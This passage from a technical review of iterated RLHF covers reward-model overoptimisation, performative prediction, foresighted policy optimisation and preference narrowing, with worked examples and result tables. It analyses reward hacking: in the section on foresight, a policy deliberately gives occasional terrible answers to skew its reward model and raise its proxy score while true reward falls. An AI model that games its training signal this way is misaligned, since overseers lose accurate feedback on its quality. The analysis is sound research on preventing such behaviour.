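No replication or larger version of the four-round experiment appears to have been published by October 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters and a gold reward model, but it collected preferences in only one round, so it offers no evidence about retraining or recovery.

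Wolf and colleagues justify their small policy partly by Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But that finding concerns a single round with a fixed reward model, so it does not show that a large policy would have as much trouble recovering as a small one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' results suggest that larger models keep their plasticity for longer. Extending the experiment would also take a lot of compute. Even with the small policy, four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 processor for each seed and configuration, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model.

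The gold model is also unusually easy to learn from because it always gives the same answer the same score, so each retrained reward model is fitted to the same target. Human raters disagree with one another, make mistakes and change their minds. With human labels, old comparisons could make the reward model less accurate, and keeping all of them might no longer be the best choice.

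## A policy that shapes the data its reward model learns from

In iterated RLHF, people correct the reward model by comparing the policy's answers, so the policy determines which errors they can find. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs, and every answer is one of two kinds. If the policy gives both kinds equally often, about 500 pairs contain one of each. If it gives the second kind 1% of the time, only about 20 do. In the two-solution example, the second solution's probability fell to 0.0000454. At that probability, the expected number of mixed pairs is 0.09, so people would probably learn nothing from 1,000 comparisons about which solution is better.

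Retraining is therefore better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. Overrated answers appear in the next comparisons, but the policy stops producing underrated ones, so they disappear from the data and their scores may never be corrected. In the earlier cases, variety only kept alternatives available. Here it can also help correct wrong scores, because a varied policy supplies more informative comparisons.

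### Predictions that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6f, where f is the published forecast of failure, because a higher forecast makes more customers withdraw their money. A forecaster who starts at f = 1 sees 80% of such banks fail and lowers the forecast to 0.8. The failure rate then drops to 68%, and further retraining moves the forecast towards 0.5. At 0.5 the forecast matches the failure rate it causes, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable and give conditions under which retraining converges to one.

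A stable prediction is not always the most accurate one. In this example, its expected squared error is 0.25, while always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 gives an error of 0.20. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes stable predictions from performatively optimal ones, which minimise the error after accounting for their own influence on the outcome. A performatively optimal prediction can still be undesirable, because a forecaster who always announces failure achieves the lower error by making four banks in five fail.

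*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm whose average regret vanishes converges to stability, no matter how the predictions affect the data. In iterated RLHF, such convergence would not show that the reward model is accurate, because a policy and a reward model can be stable together when the policy never gives the answers that the reward model underrates.

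### The policy leads and the reward model follows

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, leads by producing answers. The reward model, with parameters φ, follows by fitting its scores to those answers:

φ*(θ) = the φ that minimises L(θ, φ).

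L is the average loss on the policy's answers plus a regularisation term. The leader's full objective is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),

where J is the usual average reward minus a KL penalty. A change in θ affects F in two ways:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which PPO and similar algorithms leave out, is the parameter-steering gradient. It measures how new answers change the next reward model and how that change affects the policy's average score.

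Gauthier and colleagues show that including the second term is equivalent to replacing each answer's reward with an effective reward,

r̃(y) = r(y) + g · I(y), with I(y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(y).

Here I(y), the influence of answer y, is how the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in the training data. It depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and on the gradient of the loss on y. The vector g is the direction in which changing these parameters raises the policy's average score fastest. An answer therefore earns a bonus if training the reward model on it raises the policy's average score.

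This can help when the reward model is too crude to tell two answers apart. Suppose it must give the same score to two answers whose true rewards are 1 and 0.2. Squared-error training sets that score to the average true reward, which is 0.6 if the policy gives both answers equally often. The ordinary gradient is zero because the scores are equal. But training the reward model on the better answer raises the shared score and training it on the worse one lowers it, so the steering bonuses are +0.4 and −0.4. Adding them to the score gives effective rewards of 1 and 0.2, the same as the true rewards.

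Ordinary training can miss the solution that the full objective favours, a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. In their main account, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. In a more detailed account in the appendix, retraining may correct an error, but by then the policy has moved on to answers that the reward model misjudges for other reasons. In this second account, which resembles coevolutionary cycling, no error has to grow.

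They also prove, in a simplified case, that the loop can settle on a poor solution. An action is a vector y, its proxy reward is w · y, and large actions carry a cost. The best action for the current reward model points in the same direction as w. Retraining on that single action changes the length of w but never its direction, so the reward model learns nothing about other directions. In one of their simulations, the true reward is 10 at a target and falls with distance from it. With those settings, a reward model that started 45 degrees off target would keep the true reward below 1.66 forever. Random variation in the actions would add other directions to the data.

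### Foresighted policy optimisation

Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds the missing steering bonus to the policy's objective, multiplied by a strength γ. Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. They also replace g with the gradient of the answer's own score. With squared-error training, the relaxed correction is

−γ [r(y) − U(y)] ‖∇r(y)‖²,

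where U is the true reward. It lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones.

This version needs an oracle, a source of true rewards or preferences, to correct the policy's objective. If c stands for γ‖∇r(y)‖², the corrected reward is

(1 − c) r(y) + c U(y),

so the correction mixes the true reward directly into the score that the policy maximises. In the simulation with the linear reward model, c equals 1.2 at the target. The true reward there has a weight of 1.2 and the proxy a weight of −0.2. A policy with such direct access to the true reward should do better even if steering plays no part in the improvement.

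A second version, lookahead FPO, corrects the policy's objective without using the oracle. It uses the change in an answer's score between two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining lowers an answer's score from 2.0 to 1.7, the correction is −0.3γ. A training step should move the score towards the truth, so a fall suggests that the answer was overrated. The derivation assumes that the reward model has just trained on that answer, which is only approximately true in practice.

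### A simulation with ten dimensions

To test relaxed FPO, Gauthier and colleagues simulated a policy that chose points in a ten-dimensional space. The true reward reached its maximum of 10 at one point and fell off around it. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 gradient steps and supplied five new samples. The reward model trained on only the latest 50 samples, which came from the last ten iterations.

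Ordinary training first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With relaxed FPO, the policy came close to the peak, and the result held over five random seeds. The next experiments changed only the reward model or the buffer and used ordinary training throughout:

| Reward model | Samples kept | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 32 units | 50 | stayed far from the peak |
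| Two layers of 256 units | 50 | collapse largely disappeared |
| Two layers of 32 units | 1 or 500 | no consistent improvement from the larger buffer |
| Two layers of 32 units | all | came close to the peak |

Foresight was therefore not necessary in this setting. A larger reward model or a complete record worked about as well, without giving the policy direct access to the true reward. A buffer of 500 may have failed because it covered only the last 100 iterations, during which the policy changed little.

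The simulation does not show whether optimisation makes a policy narrow, because the spread of the policy's samples shrank from 0.1 to 0.001 on a fixed schedule, regardless of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues report no measure of diversity in this experiment or the language model experiment.

Their derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. They checked 81 points in a training run, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the formula with H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 is perfect agreement), which supports the simplification but not the formula's convexity assumption.

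### A language model as the simulated human

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and was trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. Standard training used the reward model's score alone, while the two FPO versions added their corrections to that score. The reward model compared the selected answer with a reference answer and updated only its final layer.

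A frozen copy of the same Llama model wrote the reference answers and supplied the preferences. It scored each answer's predictability as 5 minus the average cross-entropy per token. The "true reward" therefore favours text that the starting model was already likely to write. Adding this reward to the policy's objective works much like a KL penalty, so relaxed FPO may have done well partly because it kept the policy closer to its starting point.

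After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
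| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The evidence for lookahead FPO is weak. Its one-sided p-value against standard training is 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. Each method was trained only once, so the tests do not account for differences between runs. The lookahead estimate matched the oracle about 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overconfident, yet relaxed FPO clearly beat lookahead FPO when Gauthier and colleagues compared them directly.

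The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it does not show whether FPO made the answers more truthful or only reduced their truthfulness less than standard training did. Some of the wins may be due to caution, since the judge was instructed to penalise confident falsehoods. In the examples Gauthier and colleagues print, the relaxed version declines to say whether vaccines alter DNA and fails to name the United Arab Emirates. All three trained models scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

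### When foresight exploits an error

Gauthier and colleagues describe the full objective as self-correcting because it discounts overrated answers. But they also say that an answer earns a bonus if giving it makes the reward model overrate that answer. Which effect prevails depends on how the reward model generalises. With squared-error training, the exact bonus is

[U(y) − r(y)] k(y), with k(y) = g · H⁻¹∇r(y).

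The factor k(y) is positive if raising the score of y also tends to raise the policy's average score. When k(y) is positive, overrated answers lose reward, as intended. When it is negative, they gain reward, because lowering their scores raises the policy's other scores.

For example, suppose a reward model has one parameter φ and scores ordinary answers at φ and terrible ones at −φ. Their true rewards are 1 and −4. If the policy gives only ordinary answers, retraining sets φ to 1, and ordinary optimisation correctly stays there. If a share p of the answers is terrible, retraining sets φ to 1 + 3p, and the average score becomes

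(1 + 3p)(1 − 2p).

Ignoring the KL penalty, the full objective is highest at p = 1/12, where the policy gives a terrible answer one time in twelve, because the contrast raises the scores of all the ordinary answers. The average proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.04, while the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.58.

The exploit disappears if the reward model can also add a constant to all its scores. Without regularisation, squared-error training then makes the average score on the policy's answers equal their average true reward, so the policy can't gain by distorting the scores, and the full objective matches the true one. This depends on accurate labels. If the raters are biased, a foresighted policy would optimise for their bias. Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee this equality, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

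Relaxed FPO avoids this exploit in the squared-error setting because it replaces k(y) in the exact objective with an approximation, ‖∇r(y)‖², which is never negative.

Other researchers try to keep learners from taking such effects into account. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing their own data, as when a recommender system changes its mix of users. It warns that changing the training method can expose such an incentive where it previously had no effect. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent only on the reward for its next action and using an overseer's approval to account for long-term consequences. This does not directly conflict with FPO, because MONA limits foresight within a task, while FPO adds foresight across rounds of retraining. In both settings, however, an optimiser that accounts for more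 consequences can also find more ways to exploit an error.

### How a mild preference becomes near certainty

A policy can narrow through this loop even if every comparison is accurate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a method that trains directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Each answer's score W is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from the sampling distribution. With a KL penalty of strength β, the trained policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

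π_ref(y) e^(W(y)/β).

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, A to C 95% and B to C 93%. If the three answers appear equally often in the comparisons, A's average win rate exceeds B's by 0.14. If C disappears from the samples, the gap grows to 0.20, because A and B beat C almost equally often. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, A becomes 4.1 times as likely as B with C in the samples and 7.4 times as likely without it. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling more of the better answers always widens such gaps.

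Updating the reference policy can have a much larger effect. If only A and B remain and the reference policy stays fixed, the odds of A over B are 7.4 to 1 in every round. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4 each round and reach about 22,000 to 1 after five. The policy then almost never gives B, even though people still prefer it 30% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process can also oscillate when preferences are cyclic, updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. They prove that it is stable in other settings. The narrowing therefore results from design choices and does not occur in every feedback loop.

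### Reweighting old comparisons

New human judgements are expensive, so some researchers adapt the reward model without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the original comparisons so that they better represent the current policy. For answers y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = [π_new(y₁) π_new(y₂)] / [π_old(y₁) π_old(y₂)].

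If the current policy is twice as likely as the original policy to give each of the two answers in a pair, that pair gets four times the weight in training the reward model. This weighting can make a reward model that is too small to be accurate everywhere more accurate on the answers the current policy tends to give. But it adds no information about answers missing from the original data, and Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

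They trained summarisation policies in stages and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the average win rate over three runs was 62.9% for ordinary PPO and 73.6% for their method after three stages. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 64.9% for GRPO and 79.8% for their method, with one run each.

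Reweighting itself may explain little of this gain. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues limit the weights and raise them to the power 0.001. No pair can then count more than 1.0023 times, and even a pair that has become e^100 times less likely still counts about 0.9 times. Their method also makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty at each stage. They tested these parts separately, with one run per version:

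| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Reset of the value estimate and optimiser only | 60.0% |
| New KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the gain from the two-stage method thus appeared without reweighting. The tests do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would isolate the effect of reweighting. Moving the reference policy loosens the KL penalty, but weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO did not match the full method.

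Other methods use new answers but no new human judgements. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) combines early comparisons, labelled by the original reward model, with comparisons between the policy's answers before and after an update. The early comparisons should prevent forgetting as the new ones keep the reward model up to date with the policy. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers throughout PPO and reports faster training. Automatic labels can carry old errors into the new data. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that retrains the reward model on the policy's answers with synthetic labels, and it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons.

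### Why retraining helped in one study and failed in another

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduced overoptimisation over four rounds, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it could leave a policy far from the best solution. The main configurations differed in several ways:

| | Wolf and colleagues, best configuration | Gauthier and colleagues, ten-dimensional simulation |
|---|---|---|
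| Training data for the reward model | all comparisons, 4,000 by the last round | latest 50 samples |
| Reward model at each retraining | restarts from the same checkpoint | continues from its last state |
| Policy after each retraining | restarts from the original model | continues from its last state |
| Policy steps between retrainings | 6,000 | 15 |

The findings agree better when the conditions are more alike. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, ordinary training came close to the peak once every sample was kept for training the reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' study, the policy that continued from round to round with a limited sample of the data failed to recover. Keeping older data helps because a reward model trained only on recent answers can forget what it learned about earlier ones, and the policy can then return to old errors. Early data may also come from a more varied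 policy.

Capacity matters because a small reward model may be able to correct its scores in one region only by making them worse in another. Larger reward models did better in both studies. Restarting the policy helps by moving it out of the region where it was exploiting errors. It can return only if the answers there still score well under a reward model that has since trained on them. This may be why Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies improved even when the reward model used only the latest comparisons.

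This explanation fits the results, but no experiment here varies data retention, capacity and restarts together. Continuing from the latest policy is not always harmful either. Ackermann and colleagues started each stage from the previous stage's policy, and their policies improved, but they used a KL penalty of 0.05 per nat, 500 times as strong as Wolf and colleagues'.

None of these remedies reliably finds a good answer that the reward model underrates and the policy hardly ever gives. Keeping old data helps only if the data already include that answer, and restarting helps only if the original model gives it often enough. Otherwise, the comparisons need to include answers from another source, such as people or a different model.
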